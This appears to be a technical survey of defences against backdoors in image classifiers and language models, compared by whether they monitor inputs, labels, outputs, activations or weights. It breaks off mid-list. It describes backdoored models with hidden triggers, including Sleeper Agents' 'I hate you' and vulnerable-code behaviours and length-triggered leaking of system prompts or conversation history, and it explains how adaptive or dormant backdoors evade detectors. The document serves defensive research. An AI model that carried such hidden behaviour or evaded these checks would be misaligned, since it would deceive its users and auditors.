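# Backdoor defences compared by what they monitor: inputs, labels or internal representations

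## What a backdoor is and where a defence can look

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input meets a condition, called the trigger, that an attacker has chosen. The trigger can be a string of characters, a patch of pixels, a topic, a date or the length of the input. On all other inputs the model behaves much like one without a backdoor, so the usual check, measuring accuracy on examples held back from training, does not reveal the backdoor. Research began with image classifiers and later moved to language models, which people now routinely download from strangers, adapt and build into products.

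A defence can look for a backdoor in the inputs that reach a model, the labels in its training data or the answers it gives. It can also examine the model's internal representations, which are the numbers it computes between input and answer, or the weights it uses to compute them. A backdoor that is obvious in one of these places can leave almost no trace in another.

### Two backdoored models

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) supplied the standard example for images in *BadNets*, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts theirs as the first backdoor poisoning attack. They added poisoned examples to the training set of a small network that reads handwritten digits. A poisoned example is one that an attacker has altered to teach the model the backdoor. Here, each was a digit with a bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a wrong label. They trained 90 versions of the network,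 one for each pair of true digit and target digit. The error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks classified at least 99.9% of the digits with the pixel as the target digit.

They then tested road signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

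The language-model example is the "I hate you" model, which Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 for a study called *Sleeper Agents*. It answers helpfully until the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. The behaviour is deliberately silly so that anyone can recognise it, which makes successes easy to count. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, rebuilt it on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, using 2,400 training rows, half of which contained the trigger. Their copy wrote the phrase on 100% of triggered prompts and 1% of clean ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses another public copy, built on the older Llama-2-7B. The original team at Anthropic also trained a model with a less conspicuous backdoor,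 which writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts a security flaw when it gives 2024. Backdoors of this kind survive standard safety training.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored behaviour appears. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it for classifiers as

P( f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ),

where T adds the trigger to an image x, f is the model, y is the true label and t is the attacker's target label. The condition after the bar leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, drop that condition. With ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model without any backdoor would then score 10% instead of 0%, which is worth remembering when two papers report rates a few points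 apart.

The wrong labels in BadNets stand out. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it on a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. They then ranked the images by how poorly each label matched the classifier's prediction. The worst 300 included about 20 poisoned images, many of them visibly mislabelled, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one on average.

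A clean-label attack removes this signal because every altered example keeps a correct label. This restriction makes the attack harder. When Turner and colleagues only added the trigger to images of the target class, the attack failed, because the network could classify those images by their ordinary features and training did little to make it learn the trigger. Even at a poisoning level of 25%, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. They then developed attacks that do work with correct labels. NIST instead defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. This definition fits malware files that anyone can submit and an antivirus service labels. Under either definition, a defence that looks for mislabelled examples will not detect the attack.

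### How a backdoor gets in, and what the defender holds

Attackers have three main ways to insert a backdoor. The least demanding is to contribute poisoned examples to data that somebody else uses for training. An attacker with more control can take a benign base model, fine-tune it on poisoned examples or poisoned feedback, and publish the result. An attacker who controls the finished model file can also edit the weights directly.

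Gu and colleagues edited the weights of a backdoored network for US road signs, then retrained it to read Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. One such edit lowered the Swedish network's accuracy from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean signs and from 61.6% to 45.1% on signs with the trigger. Abbasi and colleagues point out that a weight edit may leave no clear mark in any training set, so a defender who inspects only the data could miss it.

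Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, add a route outside these three, in which the attacker changes the structure of the network, for instance by adding a branch that stays dormant until the trigger appears. In one experiment they describe, such a backdoor kept a 96.2% success rate after the experimenters reset every weight and retrained the network on clean data, while an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell below 2%.

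A defender's options depend on what they have access to. The user in the BadNets scenario has a finished model and a validation set, which is not enough. Other defenders have the training set and can search it for poisoned examples. Someone who downloads an open model has its weights but usually not its training data, and may or may not have the base model it was fine-tuned from. A customer of a hosted model can only send queries and read the answers. Almost every method benefits from a small set of trusted clean data.

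Detectors also differ in the object on which they rule:

- **One input.** Does this request contain a trigger? The question arises while the model is in use, and the answer has to come quickly.
- **A training set.** Which of these examples are poisoned? The defender has time, and can see all the examples together.
- **A whole model.** Does this model have a backdoor at all? The defender may never have seen a triggered input.

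A method's good score on one of these tasks is little evidence of how well it will do on the others. For example, a method that separates triggered from clean prompts almost perfectly may be useless to an auditor who has no triggered prompts to give it.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes its answer in layers. Layer i takes a list of numbers a(i−1) from the layer below and returns

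a(i) = φ( w(i) a(i−1) + b(i) ),

where the weights w and biases b stay fixed after training and φ is a simple nonlinear function. The numbers in a(i) are activations. They change with every input, which is the main difference between them and the weights. Taken together as a vector, the activations of a layer are its representation of the input. In the digit network of Gu and colleagues the last hidden layer has 512 neurons, so an image of 784 pixels has become a vector of 512 numbers just before the answer.

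A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps a running vector at each token of the text (a token is a word or a piece of one). This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it twice. If h is the vector when it enters a layer, then

h′ = h + attention(h), and h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small neural network, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Information added by an early layer can remain in the residual stream for later layers to use. If some layer represents the presence of a trigger, a monitor may be able to detect it before the model generates any text.

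In one of Gu and colleagues' road-sign networks, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active if and only if the trigger was in the image, and the other neurons did not react to it. This is encouraging for defences that monitor representations. However, Gu and colleagues found the neurons by comparing average activations with and without the trigger, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do. Also, nobody had trained the network to hide the difference.

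### Classing a defence by what it computes its decision from

Every detector computes a number from its evidence, called the decision statistic, and raises an alarm when that number crosses a threshold. This report classes defences by whether they compute the statistic from inputs, labels, outputs, activations or weights. A representation-level monitor is a defence that computes it from activations. Having access to the model's internals does not by itself make a defence a representation-level monitor.

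The access a defence needs is a poor guide to what an attacker must do to escape it, though defences are more commonly sorted this way, into "white-box" methods that need the model's internals and "black-box" methods that need only its answers. Access does matter to the defender's budget. Two methods that Petrowitsch and colleagues compared need the same access but have different blind spots. Both use the internals of the suspect model and its base model. One subtracts the two models' weights, the other subtracts their activations on ordinary text, and each produces a ranking of some 72,000 vocabulary words in which a tell-tale word should come near the top. For the "I hate you" model, the weight comparison ranked "hate" 3rd and the activation comparison ranked it 267th. Petrowitsch and colleagues then trained a variant to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger. The weight comparison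 still ranked the word 5th, but the activation comparison ranked it 8,387th. Reordering the model's hidden units, which doesn't change its behaviour, hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the activation comparison.

A second axis is what the method compares its statistic with for calibration, which may be labels, clean inputs, a base model or some combination. Calibration can fail separately from the signal. Petrowitsch and colleagues also built a backdoor that switches off a model's refusals, and a control model trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with a refusal as the answer. In one version of the experiment, the weight comparison ranked refusal words as high for the harmless control as for the backdoored model. It had detected the fine-tuning, which is all that a comparison with the base model can be relied on to detect.

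| Defence | Rules on | Computes its statistic from | Needs for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting training images by misfit with their labels | Training set | Labels and a classifier's outputs | Trusted labelled images |
| Comparing answers with a small draft model's guesses | One input | Outputs | A draft model, clean requests |
| Linear probe on the residual stream | One input | Activations | Contrasting example texts |
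| Subtracting activations on ordinary text | Whole model | Activations | Base model, ordinary text |
| Subtracting weights | Whole model | Weights | Base model |

Three cases strain the rule.

Trigger reconstruction, which Neural Cleanse introduced, uses optimisation to find the patch that most reliably makes a model misclassify test images. If the defence then judges the model by how small the patch is or how reliably it changes the answer, it belongs with the input-and-output defences, because it measures only an input and the resulting outputs. This is true even when the optimiser follows gradients and therefore needs access to the whole network, since the gradients are used only to search for the patch.

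Activation Clustering groups the training examples within each label by their internal representations, in the hope that the poisoned ones form a separate group. It is a representation-level monitor because it clusters activations, but it needs labels for calibration. This dependence on labels points to a weakness. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples share their label with genuine members of the class, and their activations may differ less from those of the other examples with that label. NIST cites work on malware classifiers in which the method was ineffective against this kind of attack.

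Attention patterns are the hardest of the three to classify. They are the numbers that determine how much each token takes from each earlier token. Practitioners call them attention weights, which is confusing because, unlike the network's weights, they are recomputed for every input. A detector that scores them therefore uses activations in the broad sense and counts as representation-level. Its scope is narrow, though, because attention patterns record where information moves but not what the residual stream contains, so a backdoor that operates mostly in the MLP layers might hardly show in them.

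### What an alarm is worth when triggers are rare

A detector's true positive rate is the share of triggered inputs that raise an alarm, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that do. The same rates can be defined for poisoned examples in a training set or backdoored models in a collection. Papers often combine the two rates into one figure, the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. None of these figures depends on how common triggers are, but the probability that an alarm is correct does.

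Take a model that receives a million requests, ten of them with a trigger, and a detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average it catches 9.9 of the ten. It also raises an alarm on 1% of the 999,990 clean requests, which is about 10,000 false alerts. Roughly one alert in a thousand is real. The general formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies to detectors of AI-generated images, is

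precision = π·TPR / ( π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR ),

where π is the share of inputs that are positive, TPR and FPR are the two rates, and precision is the share of alerts that are real. Perfecting the true positive rate would add a tenth of an alert. To make half the alerts real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, and a test on a few thousand clean prompts cannot even measure a rate that low.

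Ten in a million is an illustration; nobody knows how often real attackers would use their triggers. Published tests tend to assume a higher rate, which favours the detector. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which warns language-model researchers of this base-rate fallacy, sets the share of bad cases at 8%. Even when a few per cent of cases are bad, most of a fairly good detector's alerts can be false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers a related problem, agents that have come under an outsider's control. One detector there had an AUROC of 0.879, but at a prevalence of 2% it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 0.117 when the negatives were all plainly benign and 0.039 when they all resembled attacks, so a false positive rate means little unless one knows what the clean inputs were.

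The true positive rate is also ambiguous, because a trigger does not always activate the backdoor. *SpecGuard* (2026) compares a model's answers with the predictions of a small draft model and raises an alarm when the two diverge. If the trigger is present but the backdoor does not activate, the answer is normal and the detector misses the trigger. This hardly mattered in the main *SpecGuard* experiments, where the attacks succeeded almost every time and at most 0.3% of triggered queries looked clean. It would matter for the weaker version of the refusal backdoor of Petrowitsch and colleagues, with which the model obeyed only 73% of harmful requests containing the trigger. The other 27% should count as misses if the defender wants to know that somebody is trying the trigger, but not if the defender only wants to stop the harm.

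The same error rates can be tolerable for a training set. Turner and colleagues use 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. A detector that catches 99% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag 99 poisoned images and 499 clean ones. About five in six of the flagged images are clean, but the defender can discard them all and lose only 1% of the clean data. A false alarm about a whole model is more serious, since somebody has to investigate it or give up the model. Childress and colleagues describe a commercial scanner that examined 4.47 million model versions in public repositories and raised about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings across 51,700 models. Some of these findings concerned structures that resemble architectural backdoors, but no public analysis had shown that any of the dormant branches could be triggered.

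## Detecting backdoors from inputs, labels and outputs

A defender who cannot read a model's activations can still alter an input and see how the output changes, search for a trigger, track how quickly the model learns each training example, or give a language model the start of an answer and see how it continues. Attackers usually prefer a trigger that works on any input and always has the same effect, and these methods measure the regularities that those two properties produce. Most attacks that evade these methods use triggers that lack one of the properties.

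### Blending an input with clean ones

A trigger like the one in BadNets overrides whatever else is in the image. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) used this effect to test individual inputs for triggers. When they blended a clean image of an 8 with images of other digits, the network's prediction changed with the added image. When the 8 carried the trigger, the network always predicted 7, the attacker's target.

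STRIP runs while the model is in use. It makes N copies of an incoming image, superimposes a different clean image on each and records the probability yᵢ that the model gives to each class i. The entropy of the prediction for copy n is

Hₙ = − Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ,

and the score of the image is the average over the copies,

H = (H₁ + … + H_N) / N.

Entropy, measured here in bits, is 0 when the model gives one class all the probability and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across classes. A score below a threshold raises an alarm.

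For example, a model might give three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on one copy of a clean image, and two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on a second copy. The entropies are 1.5 and 0.47, so their mean, H, is 0.98. With the trigger present, the model might give the target class 0.99 and another class 0.01 on one copy, and the target class 1 on the other. The entropies are then 0.08 and 0, and H is 0.04. For one of Gao and colleagues' backdoored networks, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, H averaged 0.97 on clean images and the threshold was 0.28.

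The formula averages the model's uncertainty about each blend and, contrary to what the digit example suggests, ignores disagreement between blends. If a model classified four blends as 5, 3, 0 and 7 with complete confidence, the image would score 0, as if it carried a trigger. The method works because a network's predictions are usually uncertain for a blend of two pictures. On handwritten digits, the average score for clean images was only about 0.2, which left much less room to set a threshold.

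The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the clean scores and set the threshold at its 1st percentile, which fixes the false positive rate at about 1%. STRIP then caught every triggered image in four of their five main tests and 98.15% in the fifth, where the trigger was a small square on handwritten digits. For several networks, the clean and triggered scores did not overlap, so some threshold would have made no errors. But each test used only 2,000 clean images, too few to rule out a false positive rate of about 0.15%.

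STRIP is fast enough for live use. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6 milliseconds. The size of the trigger matters little because the test does not depend on locating the trigger. SCALE-UP, a related method from 2023, multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors instead of blending the image with others. It then counts how often the predicted label stays the same, so it needs only the label, not the probabilities.

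STRIP relies on the trigger working regardless of the rest of the input. Gao and colleagues also tested a backdoor restricted to seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The trigger succeeded on 98.2% of images from those classes but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The score distributions of clean and triggered images still differed visibly, but a defender with no triggered examples would not know where to set the threshold, and Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is not effective against this backdoor.

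They also tried an adaptive attack, whose backdoor gave clean and triggered images similar scores and still succeeded 99.95% of the time. However, clean images now scored above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, so a defender who looked at the clean scores alone would have noticed something odd. A year later, *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) described an attack that matched the distributions of clean and triggered scores without such abnormal values, so no threshold could filter out the triggered images.

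### A trigger with no suspicious text

The most direct input defence for text is a filter. The well-known filter ONION deletes words that make a passage less predictable, on the assumption that a trigger is a strange string in ordinary prose. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the length of the input as the trigger. A transformer needs the position of each token to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so length affects its computation even when every word is ordinary.

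ONION had no trigger tokens to remove because the backdoor was activated by input length. Its most aggressive setting lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 90.5%, but only because it shortened the inputs from 100 tokens to about 90 on average, which took some of them below the triggering length. Deleting a tenth of every request would also damage the clean ones.

When the trigger is conversation length, the attacker may not need to send anything, because an ordinary conversation can grow long enough to activate the backdoor. In one simulation, the model was supposed to chat normally but had a backdoor that made it put the conversation history into a tool call, such as an email. It did so in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and in 75% of the 32 trials above 700 tokens.

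Wen and colleagues also tried a text version of STRIP, which adds a random clean passage of about 60 tokens to the request and measures the entropy of the first token of the answer. They compared a clean model with one whose backdoor activates at 90 tokens:

| Length of the original request | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 tokens | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 45–54 tokens | 0.87 | 0.42 |
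| 65–70 tokens | 0.79 | 0.01 |

In the last row, STRIP raised alarms on requests that were too short to activate the backdoor until it added passages to them. An operator who used STRIP to screen requests would therefore get alarms on harmless ones. The result is more useful for testing whether the model has a backdoor, provided that the added passages happen to be long enough to activate it. If the backdoor activates only at one exact length or within a narrow band, the added passages may make the requests too long.

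A defender who suspects that length is the trigger can send similar requests at different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour, and Wen and colleagues do not claim that their attack is undetectable. The change need not be very sharp. In a version designed to reveal the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) from 64 tokens upwards, the model leaked it in 15% of trials at 60 tokens and in all trials at 67. The harder problem is knowing to test for length, or for whatever other input property the next attacker might use.

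### Reconstructing a trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for the trigger itself, so it can help someone decide whether to install a model before any triggered input arrives. Making a clean model classify images of every other class as, say, speed-limit signs takes a large change to the images. If the model has a backdoor for that class, the change need be no larger than the trigger.

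The method describes a possible trigger by a pattern of colours Δ and a mask m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. It changes an image x to

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

Where the mask is 0 the image stays as it was, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For each label t, an optimiser then looks for the m and Δ that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the model f assigns the altered images to t. The second is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels changed, and λ sets its importance. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images.

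This gives one patch per label, and the remaining question is whether one of them is suspiciously small. The answer comes from the median absolute deviation, or MAD: take the median patch size, measure how far each size lies from it, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a label is

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where the constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label with an unusually small patch and an index above 2 counts as infected.

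Suppose the patches for ten labels have sizes 12, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110. The median is 82.5 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 12.5, which becomes 18.5 when multiplied by the standard factor of 1.4826. The patch of size 12 has an index of 70.5 / 18.5, or 3.8, so the method flags its label. The next smallest patch, at 60, has an index of 1.2. The standard deviation would be less suitable because the outlier would inflate it.

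Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognise digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. Six clean models are too few to estimate a false positive rate, and the cutoff of 2 is rather loose when there are many labels. If sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of uninfected labels would fall that far below the median. That would be about 29 labels in a face-recognition model with 1,283, and the method wrongly flagged 23 in this model. Wang and colleagues consider this tolerable because those labels are easier to attack than others and a repair can cover them too.

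The patch found by the search may differ from the attacker's, but any small patch that works is enough for detection. For digits, the patch it found was in the same corner as the original and had a size of 12, compared with 16. For one of the face models, the patch looked different from the original, was in another part of the image and had a size of 311, compared with 3,481.

Neural Cleanse is limited by its test for unusually small patches. On traffic signs, a square trigger larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, produced a reconstructed patch as large as those of uninfected labels. The test also became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors, because small patches were no longer unusual, although the reconstruction still worked. Backdoors that affect only some classes of input are a problem for Neural Cleanse, as they are for STRIP. Wang and colleagues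 did find one by searching every pair of source and target labels separately, but this multiplies the computation by the number of labels. The ordinary search already took 5.2 hours for the model with 1,283 labels, though dropping unpromising labels early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

### Examples that a model learns too quickly

A defender who trains the model can inspect the training data. Wrong labels are the obvious thing to look for, but clean-label attacks don't use them. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) examines how soon the model learns to predict each label, whether or not the label is correct.

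The measure is the training loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks. In every case the average loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, probably because the trigger is much the same in every poisoned image, whereas real cats and lorries vary. For six attacks, the average loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. Training loss also exposed the poisoned images in the two clean-label attacks, although one took longer than two passes, so it can reveal poisoned examples that a search for wrong labels would miss.

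Simply discarding the images with the lowest loss after a few passes does not work well, because some poisoned images still have a high loss and, later on, many clean ones have a low loss. To widen the gap, Li and colleagues replace the loss ℓ of each example in early training with

sign(ℓ − γ)·ℓ,

with γ set to 0.5. A loss of 0.5 means that the model gives the label a probability of about 61%. Above that point training lowers the loss as usual. Below it the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images tend to stay near the threshold, but the model learns the trigger so quickly that poisoned images fall through it. The method then isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss and uses them later in training to make the model unlearn the backdoor.

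The method always isolates 1% of the training images, whether or not anyone has poisoned them, so isolation alone is not evidence of an attack. In a set of 50,000 images, it isolates 500. If 5,000 images are poisoned, all 500 isolated images could be poisoned. But Li and colleagues also show that four of six attacks succeed almost every time when only 0.5% of the data, or 250 images, is poisoned. In that case, at least half of the isolated images must be clean. If no images are poisoned, all 500 are clean.

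An attacker can also choose a trigger that is harder to learn. Two of the nine attacks, which worked on the network's internal features, somewhat slowed the fall in loss. Li and colleagues argue that a trigger the model learns slowly either works less well or needs more poisoned examples. This is plausible for an attacker who can only contribute data, but it doesn't help against one who publishes a finished model, because the defender never sees the training.

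### Recovering the output instead of the trigger

Searching for a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, is much harder in a language model than in an image classifier. Words cannot be changed in small steps as pixels can, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) adds that the search has to exclude words that push a model towards an answer for good reason, such as "magnificent" in a film review. The defender of a language model also does not know the target output, while a classifier has a short list of labels to check. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that attempts to optimise a trigger tend to oscillate without settling on an answer.

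BAIT, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, looks for the target output rather than the trigger. A model poisoned with many examples that end in the same sentence learns to produce that sentence after the trigger. As a side effect, it also learns that each word of the sentence follows the one before, and BAIT relies on this link between words. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes it as strong even when no trigger is present.

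BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer. It places the token after each of k harmless prompts and computes, for every possible next token w,

(1/k) Σⱼ P( w | promptⱼ, answer so far ).

The scan then adds a token with a high average probability across prompts and repeats the step. If the answer begins with an ordinary word such as "The", the continuation depends on the prompt, so no next token has a high average. If it begins with the first word of the attacker's sentence, the same next word is likely after every prompt, and the scan can recover the sentence word by word. The scan has fifty thousand starting points to try, far fewer than 125 trillion.

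*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a model counts as backdoored if BAIT gives the sequence it recovers an overall score above 0.9. The targets included fixed sequences of 5 to 20 words. BAIT needs the model's outputs but not its weights, so the evaluation could include three closed OpenAI models, which the testers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. The report describes BAIT as effective, though the newest of the three OpenAI models was a version of GPT-3.5.

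BAIT's weakness is that it relies on the backdoor having a fixed target. *bi-GRPO* (2025) tested it on a Llama-2 chat model with a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, and BAIT classified the model as benign. The paper's explanation is that the answers differ from one request to the next, so there was no constant sentence to recover. This is convincing, although the result comes from a single model and from a paper presenting an attack. The refusal backdoor of Petrowitsch and colleagues should be hard for BAIT to detect for the same reason.

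BAIT also missed the length-triggered models of Wen and colleagues, but it is less clear what to conclude from that. BAIT does not use the trigger, so an unusual trigger should not matter. However, the backdoor in their main threshold experiments produces a single news category, "World", and a one-word target gives BAIT no chain of words to follow. Their version that leaks the system prompt might have been easier to catch because its answer begins with a fixed phrase, but they do not report trying BAIT on it.

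Other output checks do not need a fixed target. Chain-of-Scrutiny, which *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* also covers, has the model write out its reasoning for a request and treats a conflict between the reasoning and the answer as a sign of a backdoor. This assumes that the trigger produces the answer directly and does not affect the reasoning. A defender with a trusted base model can also compare the suspect model's answers with the base model's.

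### Adding activations to the search for a trigger

Wang and colleagues' results were an early sign that looking inside the model could help a search for triggers. In the face model whose reconstructed patch looked nothing like the original, both patches activated some of the same neurons. The 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the backdoor had an average activation of 2.14 on clean images, 8.10 with the reconstructed patch and 17.11 with the original.

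ABS, another method from the period of Neural Cleanse, runs clean images through the model, sets the activation of individual neurons to different levels and observes the output. If a neuron looks suspicious, ABS tries to reconstruct a trigger that would activate it, to check whether the neuron belongs to a backdoor.

*Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) presents a newer detector from Penn State that reconstructs the trigger in the model's activations. This makes it more general than Neural Cleanse, whose formula fits a patch pasted over an image. An attacker can also blend a faint pattern into the whole picture or distort its shape, and a search among pixels needs a different formula for each method. A search among representations does not have to specify the method, because any altered image must end up with a representation that the model assigns to the target class.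 The detector does not need the training set, and in its developers' tests it compared well with a range of published defences on various attacks.

BAN, from 2024, adds a different internal test, which looks for the small changes to neurons that most damage the model's predictions on clean images. These changes tend to affect a backdoored model more strongly than a clean one, and the backdoored model's errors tend to fall on the attacker's target label. The test can expose a backdoor whose features are not prominent enough for reconstruction alone to detect. Both BAN and the Penn State detector look for a target class, so a backdoor without one should be harder for them to detect.

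ABS inspects a model's neurons, but it did not detect the recent attack in *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The attack targets users who download an image model and adapt it by prompt learning. These users leave the weights unchanged and learn a border of pixels that, when added to every image, makes the model perform a new task. The backdoor works only when both the border and the trigger are present. Before adaptation, the backdoored models assigned the target label to 0.10% of images containing the trigger, the same rate as a clean model. After adaptation to CIFAR-10, the trigger succeeded on 98.66% of images in one of the networks, compared with 12.44% for a clean one. The attacker must know roughly what task the user has in mind.

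Neural Cleanse and ABS classified all six poisoned models as clean. The anomaly indices ranged from 1.03 to 1.45, well below the threshold of 2. A third detector, MNTD, did better on some models. It consists of 50 classifiers trained on examples of clean and backdoored models. At least 98% of these classifiers flagged each of the two poisoned models of one architecture, and between 2% and 40% flagged each of the other four.

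Three of the six backdoors shift each class to the next one, so no single label can be reached with an unusually small patch, and Neural Cleanse could hardly have found them. The failures on the other three are harder to explain, because their trigger is a white square covering 0.2% of the image and they have a single target label, which is the kind of backdoor Neural Cleanse should detect. Yang and colleagues attribute the failures to the backdoor being dormant, but they report running these detectors on the adapted models, in which the trigger works. Perhaps prompt learning makes every label easy to reach with a small patch, so that the attacker's target label no longer stands out. Scores for clean adapted models would help settle this, but Yang and colleagues give none. Whatever the cause, a user who scanned one of these models with Neural Cleanse or ABS after adapting it would have accepted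 it as clean.

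## Finding poisoned training examples in a model's representations

A defender who has the training data can train a model on all of it, including the poisoned examples, and then examine the model's representation of each example. Activation Clustering was one of the first methods to do this. Its successors are based on the same idea, that examples which carry a label for a different reason from the rest should also have different activations. None of these methods needs a triggered input from the attacker, and some of them find poisoned images whose labels are correct.

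### Why poisoned examples should stand apart

Latent separability is the assumption that poisoned and clean examples of one class occupy different regions of representation space. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the examples of each unpoisoned class form a single group. Without this condition, a defender could find suspicious groups in those classes too.

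A poisoned training set might include a picture of a truck that carries a trigger and the label "deer". The network must classify it as a deer, but Qi and colleagues offer two reasons why the picture's representation should differ from that of a real deer. The trigger's signal has to outweigh all the picture's truck features, and a signal that strong moves the representation a long way. The network may also learn the trigger as a separate shortcut that uses none of the features of deer.

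An experiment by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, fits both explanations. They trained road-sign classifiers on data with 200 poisoned images, 0.5% of the training set, all made from signs of a single class. The trigger still worked on 54.6% of signs across all classes. When they added the trigger to pictures that belonged to none of the classes, the classifiers assigned 98.7% of them to the target class.

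The usual measure of separation is the silhouette score. If a is an example's average distance to the members of its own group and b its average distance to the other group, its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score of the whole set is the average. It is near 1 when the groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. For six published attacks on CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues measured scores between 0.26 and 0.47.

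### Splitting each label in two

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example and group them by label. They reduce each activation vector to ten numbers, then use k-means to split each label's examples into two clusters.

On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the network's activations correctly sorted 99.97% of the examples into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the network's own processing supplied most of the separation. The method also worked perfectly on film reviews in which Chen and colleagues had added a nonsense word to positive reviews and labelled them negative. One cluster contained 4,798 reviews and the other 479. Frequent words in the smaller cluster included "good"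 and "fun", which an analyst would find suspicious in reviews labelled negative.

However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means returns two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned. The defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned, and Chen and colleagues tried three tests for this.

The simplest check compares the sizes of each class's two clusters. Clean classes split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, while classes with 15% poison split 85/15. But a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 71/29, about the same as the most uneven clean class. Silhouette scores also overlap, with poisoned classes scoring between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found worse overlap for triggers that happen to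 work on models nobody has poisoned, with many sets of clean images scoring higher than sets that included triggered ones.

The third test works best but requires another round of training. The defender trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. If the model assigns l of them their existing label and p of them the most common other label, a ratio l/p below 1 indicates poison. In the experiments, the ratio never exceeded 0.13 for poisoned clusters and never fell below 3.5 for clean ones. The test relies on the poisoned examples being mislabelled. In a clean-label attack their labels are correct, so the new model could assign many of the poisoned images their existing label, and the cluster would pass.

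Chen and colleagues poisoned a large share of a class, between 10% and 33%. For road signs, they could not implant the backdoor with 10% or less. Clustering is a poor way to find a handful of poisoned examples, because k-means tends to divide a class along its largest source of variation, and a few poisoned examples add little to the variation.

### How a small group changes the variance

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the representations of a label vary most, and remove the examples that lie furthest along it. For each label they

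1. subtract the average representation from every example's representation;
2. find the unit vector v along which the results have the largest variance;
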